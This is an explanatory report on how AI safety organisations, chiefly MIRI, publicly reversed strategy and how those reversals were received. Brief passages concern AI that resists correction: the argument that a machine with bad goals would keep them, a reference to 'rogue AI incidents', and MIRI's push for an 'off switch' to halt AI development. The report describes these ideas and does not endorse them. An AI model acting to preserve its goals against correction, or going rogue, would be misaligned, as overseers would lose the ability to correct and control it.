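# How AI safety organizations have changed strategy in public, and how the changes were received

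## What is a public change of strategy, and what would show how it was received?

A public change of strategy, or reversal, happens when an organization openly drops a belief, plan, piece of advice or promise that it had stated in public, or adopts the opposite. Several of the best-known organizations in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, have done this since 2020. In a quiet revision, by contrast, the organization rewrites its published advice or policy without saying that its position has changed, and readers find out only if they compare the old text with the new.

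Most of the cases come from four organizations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and became known for research on how to control AI systems smarter than people. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers meant to do good and runs a widely used job board. Open Philanthropy is a large grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of a partnership between the couple's foundation and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that sets out the safeguards its more capable models require.

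Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier AI companies, meaning they build the most capable AI models. People in the field try to distinguish two kinds of technical work at these companies. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, while capabilities work makes the systems more powerful. The two are sometimes hard to separate. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. Most researchers count it as an alignment technique, but it has arguably sped up the whole field, because a model that does what people want is more useful and more companies build on it. Two people who both fear a catastrophe can therefore disagree about whether the same job makes one more likely. An organization can also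 come to oppose jobs it used to recommend without changing its aim.

### Who does the judging

The field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022, and that 600 of them work on technical problems. Much of the field overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its members argue on two discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong, where the organizations also announced most of their changes.

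Many of these people have ties to several of the organizations. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses all this in a footnote to its advice on whether to work at such companies. A commenter in *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list* points out that when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, two OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also advisers to Open Philanthropy. A person who praises or attacks one of these organizations in public may therefore also be hoping for its money or have a friend on its staff, though these ties don't prove bad faith.

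The general public plays little part in how these changes are received, at least for the nonprofits, because few people have heard of them. Elsey and Moss (2025), in *Wave 2 of Pulse*, surveyed about 5,600 US adults and estimated that 62% had heard of OpenAI, 4% of Open Philanthropy and roughly 1% of 80,000 Hours. Even the low figures may be too high, since 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up to check for false claims.

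### Five things that people call reversals

The simplest kind of change is a *revised belief*, where an organization stops believing some claim about the world. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, started out in 2000 assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and decided within a few years that he had been wrong. With an *abandoned plan*, the organization keeps its goal but gives up on a way of reaching it, as when MIRI announced in December 2020 that the research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

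*Changed advice* is a change in what an organization tells other people to do. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) announced an update in August 2024 and wrote that the events of the past year had left 80,000 Hours more concerned about such jobs. If the old advice was wrong, much of the harm falls on people outside the organization, such as someone who has already spent the year in a job they took because of it.

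A *withdrawn commitment* is a promise about future conduct that the organization cancels. The example is Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, which the company withdrew in February 2026. People are supposed to revise a belief when the evidence changes, but a promise is useful mainly because it still holds when keeping it has become inconvenient. Withdrawing a promise is therefore different from revising a belief, though a company has every reason to present it as the same thing. Other people also rely on promises. 80,000 Hours had cited Anthropic's policy as an example of how a responsible company might lead its industry, and thought it had influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies.

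The last kind of case is the *contested decision*, a past choice that critics regard as a mistake but the organization has not reversed. The critics wait for an admission, while the organization keeps defending the choice or never disowns it. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI may be an example. This report includes such cases because a study of only the organizations that recanted would not show what happens to those that don't.

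Real cases combine these kinds of change. When MIRI turned to policy work in 2023, it had both given up its belief that governments would not act and dropped a plan. The classification matters most when an organization says it updated its view and its critics say it broke its word.

### Trust in competence and trust in integrity

Someone who says "I trust them less now" about an organization may have less confidence in its competence, meaning how well it judges and performs, or in its integrity, meaning whether it is honest and keeps its word. This distinction comes from research on trust in individuals. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) defines trust in competence as the perception that a person has the skills a job requires, and trust in integrity as the perception that the person adheres to principles one finds acceptable.

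People also weigh evidence about competence and honesty in opposite ways. A skilled person can do badly on an off day, but an unskilled person cannot easily do brilliantly, so one success is strong evidence of competence, while one failure is fairly weak evidence of incompetence. A single dishonest act counts for more than a single honest one, because dishonest people behave honestly whenever it suits them, while observers assume that only a dishonest person would act dishonestly. As Kim and colleagues put it, a person who embezzles once is an embezzler, however many years pass without another theft.

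When a research institute announces that its main programme has failed, readers learn that it misjudged something important, perhaps for years, which should lower their trust in its competence. They also learn that it was willing to say so when it could have kept quiet, which should raise their trust in its integrity. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which a science blogger who admitted an error was seen as less expert but as having more integrity. The paper's own first study found the gain in perceived integrity but no loss in perceived expertise.

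It is less clear how large the gain should be. If single honest acts count for little, an admission ought to earn credit mainly when it clearly harms the organization, for instance by giving donors a reason to leave. On this account, a withdrawn commitment is harder to recover from, because however frank the company is, it is announcing that it will not do what it said. Some readers may still see the withdrawal as a failure of competence and conclude that the company was foolish to make the promise. All of this carries over only partly, because Kim and colleagues studied people who had little or no history with the person they were judging, while some of MIRI's readers have followed it for two decades.

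### What the signs of reception can and cannot show

Forum comments are the most informative source, but also the easiest to misread. Commenters give reasons, often in detail, and the organization sometimes replies. But comments cannot show how common each view is, because commenters select themselves. People who have drifted away from the community will probably not return to say so, and grant applicants may hesitate to criticize the grantmaker.

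Vote totals on the EA Forum don't show how many people supported a post or comment, because some users' votes count for more than others'. Under the rules in the forum's *Vote strength*, a newcomer's ordinary vote adds one point, while a "strong" vote from a user with 25,000 points of karma (the site's measure of standing) adds ten. The maximum is sixteen. A score of 60 could therefore come from sixty newcomers or from six established users. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, one user objected that the gap was too wide and described a fairly reasonable comment that only their own strong vote had kept above zero. Another replied that weighted votes help keep moderation sustainable. Because the totals lean towards the opinion of established members, they are useful evidence of what those members think, but not of what readers as a whole think. The forum also counts agreement separately,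 so a comment can have a negative score even if more voters agree with it than disagree.

Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on community health survey results*, asked 398 members of the EA community how far they trusted several organizations, a year after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive had publicly promoted effective altruism. Most respondents trusted both Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Trust in Open Philanthropy had slipped slightly since the end of 2022, and the drop for 80,000 Hours was too small to be sure of. Repeated measurements like this are rare, but this one has serious gaps. People who had left the community were much less likely to answer. Respondents who came by email invitation were more satisfied with the community than those who came from elsewhere, mainly the forum, so recruitment affected the result. Too few people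 answered both times for the researchers to match their answers, and an earlier report on the same community, Rethink Priorities' *FTX community response survey results*, had warned that a before-and-after difference can arise because different people answer at different times. The question was also about trust in general, so a small fall after a financial scandal cannot be attributed to a change in career advice, and a single rating does not separate trust in an organization's competence from trust in its integrity.

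Donations are stronger evidence of how a change was received than clicks are, because giving costs money. But a few large funders can outweigh everyone else, and their giving depends as much on the markets as on what anyone announces. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's pace, and that one of its grantees, Redwood Research, had received $36 million in a single grant. He also cited an estimate that the stock-market listings then planned by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. With so much new money, an AI safety group's income could rise after almost any change of strategy. Some of that money will come from people whose fortunes depend on Anthropic, so it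 is a poor guide to what disinterested donors think of Anthropic's conduct.

Staff moves are also evidence of how a change was received, because changing jobs takes some sacrifice and insiders know more than donors do. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* names two people who left OpenAI for work elsewhere: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI. The page gives career advice to company employees, so its examples are not a random sample. It is just as hard to infer what people think from their decision to stay, since pay that rewards long service keeps some of them in place after they think they should go. Silence after leaving can also mislead. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticize the company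 or mention that they had signed, so the silence of someone who left in those years is not evidence that they were content.

Press coverage reaches people who never read forums, and reporters can ask questions that the organization would rather avoid. Coverage also favors famous names, so when newspapers ignore a change at a nonprofit that 1% of Americans have heard of, that doesn't show that its followers were indifferent. Some coverage mostly repeats the organization's own assessment. Much of Smith's article, for example, is an interview in which the chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that the organization's early bets on AI safety have "aged really well".

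Open letters show who is willing to endorse an opinion publicly, at some risk to their reputation. But the organizers choose the wording, and nobody publishes a list of those who declined to sign. Broad wording also attracts signers who agree on little else. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies continued to build AI, joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

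Even with better data, none of these measures could show what would have happened without the change. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and public interest in AI risk jumped just as MIRI was rethinking its strategy. 80,000 Hours grew warier of AI companies during the same months that OpenAI's board fired its chief executive and lost the ensuing struggle with him, and several of the company's senior safety staff resigned. A rise in donations or widespread anger in such a period could have several causes. The most useful evidence is probably a named person who says they acted because of the change and gives something up by doing so. One such case is better evidence of cause than a hundred votes, but it doesn't show how many others feel the same.

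### Four questions for every case

Comparing what an organization said before and after a change requires dated texts, because web pages get overwritten. The 80,000 Hours article on frontier companies still carries its original date of June 2023, but most of its text is from the 2024 update. A forum copy, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, preserves the earlier wording.

What prompted the change? The organization's own explanation is the place to begin, and the timing sometimes suggests another.

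An organization can easily announce a change of strategy without acting on it. Evidence of what it did differently has to come from its budgets, hiring, job listings and grants, and, for a company, from how it applies its safety policy once the policy begins to restrict what it does.

Evidence of how a change was received includes who responded and how. A funder, a former employee, a competitor and an anonymous commenter may all call the change a "betrayal", but it matters which of them had relied on what changed.

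## Why did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute declare that its main research had failed?

When MIRI announced in December 2020 that its main line of research had largely failed, it had already changed direction four times. The first change was the most drastic. Yudkowsky had founded the institute in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. That goal makes sense if greater intelligence brings greater morality, because a mind smarter than ours would then know better than we do what is right and would act on it. There would be little to fear from building one and a lot to lose by waiting.

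Yudkowsky dropped the belief once he looked properly at how anyone would make such a mind benevolent, which he called the Friendly AI problem. The old view confuses knowing what people consider good with wanting to do it. A machine could predict our moral judgments perfectly and use the predictions only to get around us. Becoming smarter would not fix its goals either. MIRI illustrates this with a story about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, because he cares now about the people he would kill. A machine with bad goals has a similar reason to keep them. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, gave examples of the confused things that serious people, including Yudkowsky, were still saying in 1998. One was that an AI smart enough to kill us would be smart enough to see that it shouldn't.

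The institute turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about threats to human survival and about reasoning well. In 2013 it took its present name, handed its annual conference and its rationality training to other organizations, and concentrated on mathematics. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records MIRI's reasons for focusing on technical work. MIRI argued that somebody had to start on the technical problems and nobody else would, that some facts that matter for strategy emerge only when people try to design the systems, and that technical work attracted cleverer people than strategy research did.

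MIRI calls this mathematical work agent foundations. Textbook theory treats an agent as standing outside its environment, like a player looking down at a chessboard. MIRI wanted a theory that also covered real AIs, which are part of the world they reason about and much smaller than it. Such an AI has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other. MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Soares did not expect engineers to use it. He called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

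### The programme that began in 2017

In its fundraising post at the end of that year, MIRI (2017) said it was starting on new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. Outsiders know the new work only in outline. Developers train most modern AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to an enormous number of numerical settings to reduce the system's errors. The resulting systems often work very well, but nobody designed their inner workings, which are hard to interpret. Soares thought a very powerful system of this kind would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made great progress on its robustness.

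MIRI therefore looked for a basis for optimization other than gradient descent, one that would be transparent and possible to align from the start. It also hoped to find pieces of cognition that people could understand as cognition, without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. Its research also included computer experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had previously tested that way.

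MIRI needed programmers for this work. It wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language that appeals to the mathematically minded, and announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer. Soares believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could now speed up the research, whereas earlier only an unusual kind of mathematician could. The institute set out to hire ten research staff over 2018 and 2019, and its 2018 fundraising post reported a gain of two so far.

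Soares wrote that the new algorithms would not be doing practical jobs like sorting pictures of cats any time soon, and that for the moment people would have to judge progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. This reliance on abstract argument seems to me the programme's most awkward feature, because it gave the researchers themselves few ways to find out that they were on the wrong track. Soares was still confident in the work. Benya Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of it about three years before, and Soares wrote that, having watched it develop, "none of us expect this research to die soon".

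### Secret by default

In the same post, MIRI announced that it had stopped publishing most of its results. Under its "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, a result stayed inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

One reason was that a better understanding of alignment might help other people build more powerful AI. Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, which makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't make the computer faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, Soares thought it should share them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognize a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance whether his colleagues' ideas would be more like interval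 arithmetic or probability theory, so he favored waiting to share them.

He also thought that publishing inhibited thinking. Researchers who worried that an idea might be dangerous tended to stop themselves from having it, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues at once and consider its dangers only when someone proposed to publish it. Writing for outsiders also took time. Soares compared MIRI's work to the hundreds of pages of notes in which the physicist Michael Faraday recorded intuitions about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. MIRI's ideas were still at the stage of Faraday's notes, Soares argued, and few people would gain much from reading them.

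He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less criticism and advice from researchers elsewhere, and would give donors less to go on. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought MIRI could bear them because money was no longer so scarce. The lost criticism probably mattered most, because MIRI had just given up nearly all of its sceptical readers, and a programme with few demonstrations needs them more than most research does.

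MIRI's winter fundraiser opened a few days later and raised $946,981 from 345 donors, passing its first target of $500,000 but not its second of $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018). Secrecy may have put some people off, but the total alone isn't enough to tell.

### "Largely failed"

MIRI gave the first public sign of trouble in December 2019, when it reported steady progress on the new research but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) published an update by its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, in which Soares said the project had "largely failed".

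Soares meant by this that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work. They had not shown that the approach was impossible, and many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind it.

He did not know why it had failed. MIRI might have carried out a good idea badly, the problem might be too hard, or the theory might be wrong. The reason mattered, since another team should try again if the execution was at fault, but not if the theory was wrong. Because the work was secret, outsiders could not help settle the question or learn much from the failure.

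Part of the case for stopping was that research can fail just by being too slow. The field has to solve alignment before somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If MIRI's programme needed thirty years to produce new foundations for AI, and a company using ordinary methods built AGI in fifteen, the programme would be nearly worthless, however sound its theory.

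The argument is reasonable, but it favors stopping only if there is something better to do with the time. MIRI no longer believed in its old plan but had not yet found a replacement. Its leaders were as pessimistic as ever about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from other researchers, and Soares described the institute as "regrouping". It might house several approaches, commit to a new one, or carry parts of the old research forward in another form.

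Some of the project's staff left MIRI because they were particularly suited to work it was moving away from. Others stayed to try to rescue the research, and others turned to new experiments. MIRI did not say how many did each.

MIRI's work on agent foundations continued, and in the update it singled out two pieces of public theory from that year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the line between an agent and its environment as dependent on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. At least one LessWrong user nonetheless took the news to mean that MIRI was abandoning its approach to agent foundations, and a MIRI employee explained that the cuts applied only to the directions begun in 2017.

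The news sounded worse on LessWrong than in MIRI's newsletter. MIRI's LessWrong summary used the words "largely failed" in its opening sentence. In the newsletter, MIRI wrote that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back.

The institute was not short of money. It listed roughly $6.4 million in funding: $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder had published a long criticism of the institute in 2012, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work, and about $1.1 million from everyone else. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, above its forecast of $6.8 million, mainly because it had moved staff to rural areas during the pandemic. It planned to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, so the failure did not lead to a sharp budget cut. It also decided not to hold a fundraiser that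 winter until it had firmer plans to offer. As a result, its small donors never judged the announcement through their donations, as the 345 donors of 2018 had, in effect, judged its secrecy.

### Two years without a plan, and "Death with Dignity"

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting its older research on a smaller scale, and arguing with other alignment researchers, partly in public. In one of these exchanges in late 2021, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he did not see a way out through hard work alone.

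On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay on LessWrong titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

Despite its bleak language, the essay proposed a way to stay motivated. Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one unit of dignity. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Someone who measures progress this way can take satisfaction in a small improvement without pretending that it will save the world. Most of the essay warned against such pretence. Yudkowsky told readers not to base plans on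 a comforting assumption that is probably false, not to lie to keep up other people's spirits, and not to do anything unethical out of desperation.

The post was published on April Fools' Day, which made it unclear whether Yudkowsky was serious. Near the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether the post is a joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky replies, and adds that it is a preview of what he might need to say later if matters get desperate enough. When the questioner asks how to decide which version to believe, he answers that the way to decide is to figure out what is true.

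Many readers could not tell whether MIRI had changed its strategy. One asked whether this was the institute's policy, and another suspected that the joke was meant to give Yudkowsky deniability. A colleague at MIRI then posted a clarification, approved by Yudkowsky and Soares, which said that the pessimism was sincere and that only the title and the answer about April Fools were jokes. It added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's outlook. Five of them had answered a survey the year before, and their estimates of the risk ranged from 66% to 98%.

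One reader wrote that the essay, along with another recent report, had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, while a computer science student at MIT wrote that it had persuaded two of a group of three friends not to work on AI at all. Many commenters, including some who disagreed with Yudkowsky, upvoted it because they wanted to know what he really thought. The reply post *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted his claim about the odds for the sake of argument but objected to the essay's attitude as demotivating and depressing. It proposed playing to one's outs instead, a phrase from card games, where "outs" are the cards that could still win a losing hand.

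I think the joke was a mistake even by the essay's own standards, because Yudkowsky was asking people to face reality while leaving them unsure what he was asserting. The timing made it worse, since MIRI had promised in 2020 to explain its new strategy once its plans were firmer, and the essay was the closest thing to an explanation that most readers had seen. The colleague who wrote the clarification conceded that a proper strategy post was overdue. MIRI did not publish one until January 2024, when it described its turn to public communication and policy. It sent out no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024 (MIRI 2024).

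### How people judged the failure

People were arguing about whether anyone could assess MIRI's secret research before that research failed. At the end of 2019 a reviewer of AI safety charities wrote that donors can't give money to people just because they say they are doing good things. The reviewer added that MIRI might be publishing nothing because it had nothing worth publishing, or because its staff enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets. A defender answered that few outsiders had checked MIRI's research even when it was public. He also took MIRI's admission of slow progress as a sign that it cared about saying true things. But he admitted that he relied on such reports, and feared that without them he might learn after five years that the staff had long since come to think the work was doomed.

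MIRI did well on that score, reporting disappointment after about three years and failure after four. It could have stayed silent for much longer, because the programme was secret and outsiders could not have known it was going badly. The admission is therefore better evidence of honesty than one from an organization whose failures are public anyway. However, MIRI had already received most of that year's money and was not asking for more, so it risked less by admitting failure than it might have.

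MIRI admitted that its main research had failed without giving the evidence behind that conclusion. When it was raising money in late 2025, a commenter on the EA Forum asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. The commenter also asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI knew, and which failures had been reasonable bets at the time. If some work was too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested, MIRI could at least give the hours and money spent on it. These are modest requests, and other charities that work on speculative projects answer similar ones.

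A MIRI employee replied, speaking only for himself, that the research push "was absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. He described it as an ambitious project on a speculative idea that "had a shot at being amazing". (He dated it to 2020 and 2021, but he presumably meant the programme that began in 2017.) He may be right, since a good bet can lose, but judging the bet requires knowing the odds when it was made, and only people inside MIRI have seen the research needed to estimate them. He added that MIRI's staff seem to be well calibrated about their projects' chances, meaning that projects succeed about as often as they predict. The clearest public forecast about this project doesn't support him. Soares wrote in November 2018 that nobody at MIRI expected the research to die soon, and MIRI gave up on it as its main work 25 months later.

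Other critics think MIRI's explanation of its failure overlooks flaws in the plan itself. MIRI had planned to build an AI powerful enough to transform the world, and moved away from that plan mainly because alignment turned out to be so difficult. Wei Dai, who had opposed the plan since 2004, argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that it would have been a bad plan even if alignment had been easy. He says it relied on novel and disputed philosophy, and that a small team could never have been confident it had found every hidden problem. The team would have had to either leave its AI switched off, which made the plan pointless, or switch it on recklessly. Dai also argues that success would have put enormous power in a few hands, without the consent of a public that would not have trusted them with it, and that the plan predictably inspired others, including the founders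 of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

One reply was that the plan's supporters had always known it was bad but thought the alternatives were worse, so listing its faults doesn't show that they chose wrongly. Another disputed the link to DeepMind. Yudkowsky's talks and introductions may well have helped the company get started, but he could have given them without planning to build anything, and DeepMind's founders probably never saw MIRI as a rival.

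People also disputed whether MIRI had ever planned to build a Friendly AI itself. A commenter who had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade remembered its goals as making technical progress, creating a public research field, and making decision-makers wiser. Others cited documents from 2001 and a video posted in 2011 in which Yudkowsky describes building a Friendly AI as the institute's mission. By 2013, MIRI's revised mission statement said that it would build such an AI only "as necessary". After rereading the old discussions, the commenter conceded that people had seriously debated whether to just build it. He still thought that MIRI deserved credit for stopping and changing course when its confidential research didn't work out.

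MIRI has been much less open about its old ambition to build the AI itself than about its failed research. Dai remarks that everyone on LessWrong knew about this ambition twelve years earlier, but that proving it now requires evidence that is hard to find.

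## How was MIRI's turn to public communication and policy received?

By January 2024 MIRI had a plan again, which Malo Bourgon, by then its chief executive, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. He wrote that the institute had already changed course during 2023. MIRI (2024) set three objectives, in this order: to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, to explain the danger to a broad audience, and to continue some research. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands. Communication was mainly a way to bring about the halt. Research would still include alignment, but Bourgon expected research to be a lower priority than the other two objectives.

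He gave two reasons. The first was that MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The second was that MIRI had more hope of persuading people. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had published an article in TIME magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. It was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and many readers without technical training reacted more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, had begun to speak publicly about the danger. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that autumn, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.

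MIRI had long put more hope in alignment than in an international ban, despite the lack of progress on alignment, because the obstacles to a ban seemed so obvious. It came to favor policy work, which Bourgon wrote seemed very unlikely to save humanity, because every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. MIRI still thought the situation was bleak, though a little less so than a year earlier, because the public conversation about AI had shifted. It was slow to tell outsiders about its new plan. In his *Written statement* (2023) to the Senate forum, Bourgon still described MIRI as a research nonprofit that studied the technical problems of making AI safe.

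MIRI published an objection from one of its own staff, Lisa Thiergart, in a footnote. She agreed that the institute could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but thought that research remained its advantage over other organizations in the longer term. She wanted more people doing experiments, and technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She thought the debate lacked strong technical arguments aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers inside AI companies. MIRI was proposing to offer philosophical arguments to the public instead. She also expected more from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from new laws in the next one to three years.

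Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with her from the opposite side. According to another footnote, both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways to enhance human intelligence first, then leave alignment to the people with enhanced intelligence.

### "Shut it down"

In May, MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, wrote more bluntly that MIRI aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024). She feared that political bargaining would weaken any lesser proposal until it was useless. She argued that politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their children. In the meantime, MIRI asked governments and companies to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt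 dangerous AI projects if they later decided to.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She declined, partly because many other organizations already were. She wrote that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but watered the message down in public. She also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full message would justify such drastic measures. She accepted that some people might ignore MIRI or stop inviting it for a while.

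This makes the reception harder to judge. If MIRI meant to sound extreme, moderate people finding it extreme doesn't show that it failed, and MIRI could explain away almost any hostile reaction on the same grounds. But Duleba named an audience whose criticism ought to count. She wrote that discussions with very technical people were important for "putting ourselves on trial", and that only they could hold MIRI to a high enough standard.

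### New teams and a bestseller

At the start of 2024, two people handled MIRI's communications, and one of them, Rob Bensinger, had largely done the job alone since 2014. By the end of 2025 the team had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI also set up a Technical Governance Team, which studies how countries could agree to a halt and check each other's compliance.

The change shows in MIRI's budget, which stayed about the same size but went to quite different work. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, a little less than in 2020, when it worked mainly on alignment research. It forecast spending of about $8 million for 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and the rest for operations. Most of the research money was for governance, and MIRI described its remaining alignment work as a small amount.

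Some of the people who had done the older research struggled to find funding and a place to work. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one reader wrote that a new network had applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received relatively little. The researchers still had no institution to work in and were mostly applying for money individually.

The main product of the new strategy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. It argues that anyone who builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods will cause human extinction. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Its endorsers included Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting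 the book than it earned from it. In an appeal for donations, MIRI reported that various members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking, but it did not name them. One public sign of the book's influence came in January 2026, when Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026).

The governance team drafted a treaty to go with the book, then developed it into a fuller proposal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose to stop dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep applications that are already safe. The team also took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI, and one of its researchers spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board. This work is closer to what Thiergart had asked for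 than the plan she objected to, although the team's main subject is how to enforce a halt.

By mid-2026 MIRI was also running AI StopWatch, a daily news service. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) says it covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, in the hope that readers who come for the other subjects will become more interested in the long-term risks. In the same quarter MIRI published an opinion piece in *The Hill* calling on the US government to lead a global halt, and its governance team had six papers due to appear at a machine learning conference. Duleba had written in 2024 that MIRI would not invest in protests or grass-roots advocacy, but the 2026 newsletter gave the time and place of a "Stop the AI Race" march and urged readers to contact their representatives. Although MIRI was not organizing the march, it had moved somewhat from her position without commenting on the change.

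That autumn MIRI said that the global conversation on AI had begun. It cited a resignation from Anthropic, calls by company heads and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of rogue AI incidents. MIRI may have prepared some people to take these events seriously, but the events themselves suggest that much of the change had other causes.

### Humility, or giving up?

The warmest responses on the EA Forum came from people who already wanted AI development to slow down. One commenter, who had hoped for the change "for a while", congratulated Bourgon and called it rational, timely and humble. Another agreed completely that this was an emergency and that research could continue once the necessary laws were in place. A third admired the humility it must have taken for one of the oldest and most prestigious alignment organizations to put policy ahead of research, and guessed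 that the decision had been painful for people who had devoted their lives to finding a technical solution.

It is hard to tell how much these readers admired MIRI for changing course and how much they simply liked the new course. The first two would presumably have been dismayed if MIRI had announced just as frankly that it was dropping policy for mathematics. The third is better evidence that a reversal can earn respect for its own sake, because he praised the sacrifice the decision required of the people who made it.

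Even admirers doubted that MIRI had the right staff. One wrote that it had hired people for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and that politics might need quite different skills. The communications team's first year gave this worry some support. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe wrote that the team agreed about the danger but disagreed surprisingly often about how to explain it. The senior staff knew the many ways clever people misunderstand MIRI's arguments, the new writers knew how to teach difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, and each group frequently doubted the other's methods. By the spring, Duleba had concluded that these disagreements were a major obstacle to publishing anything. The new website missed its planned launch dates, and some of the team were disappointed by how little they wrote. The book's sales a year later resolved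 part of the doubt by showing that MIRI could reach a large audience. It is still unclear whether MIRI can change laws, and by its own account no governments were coordinating a response at the end of 2025.

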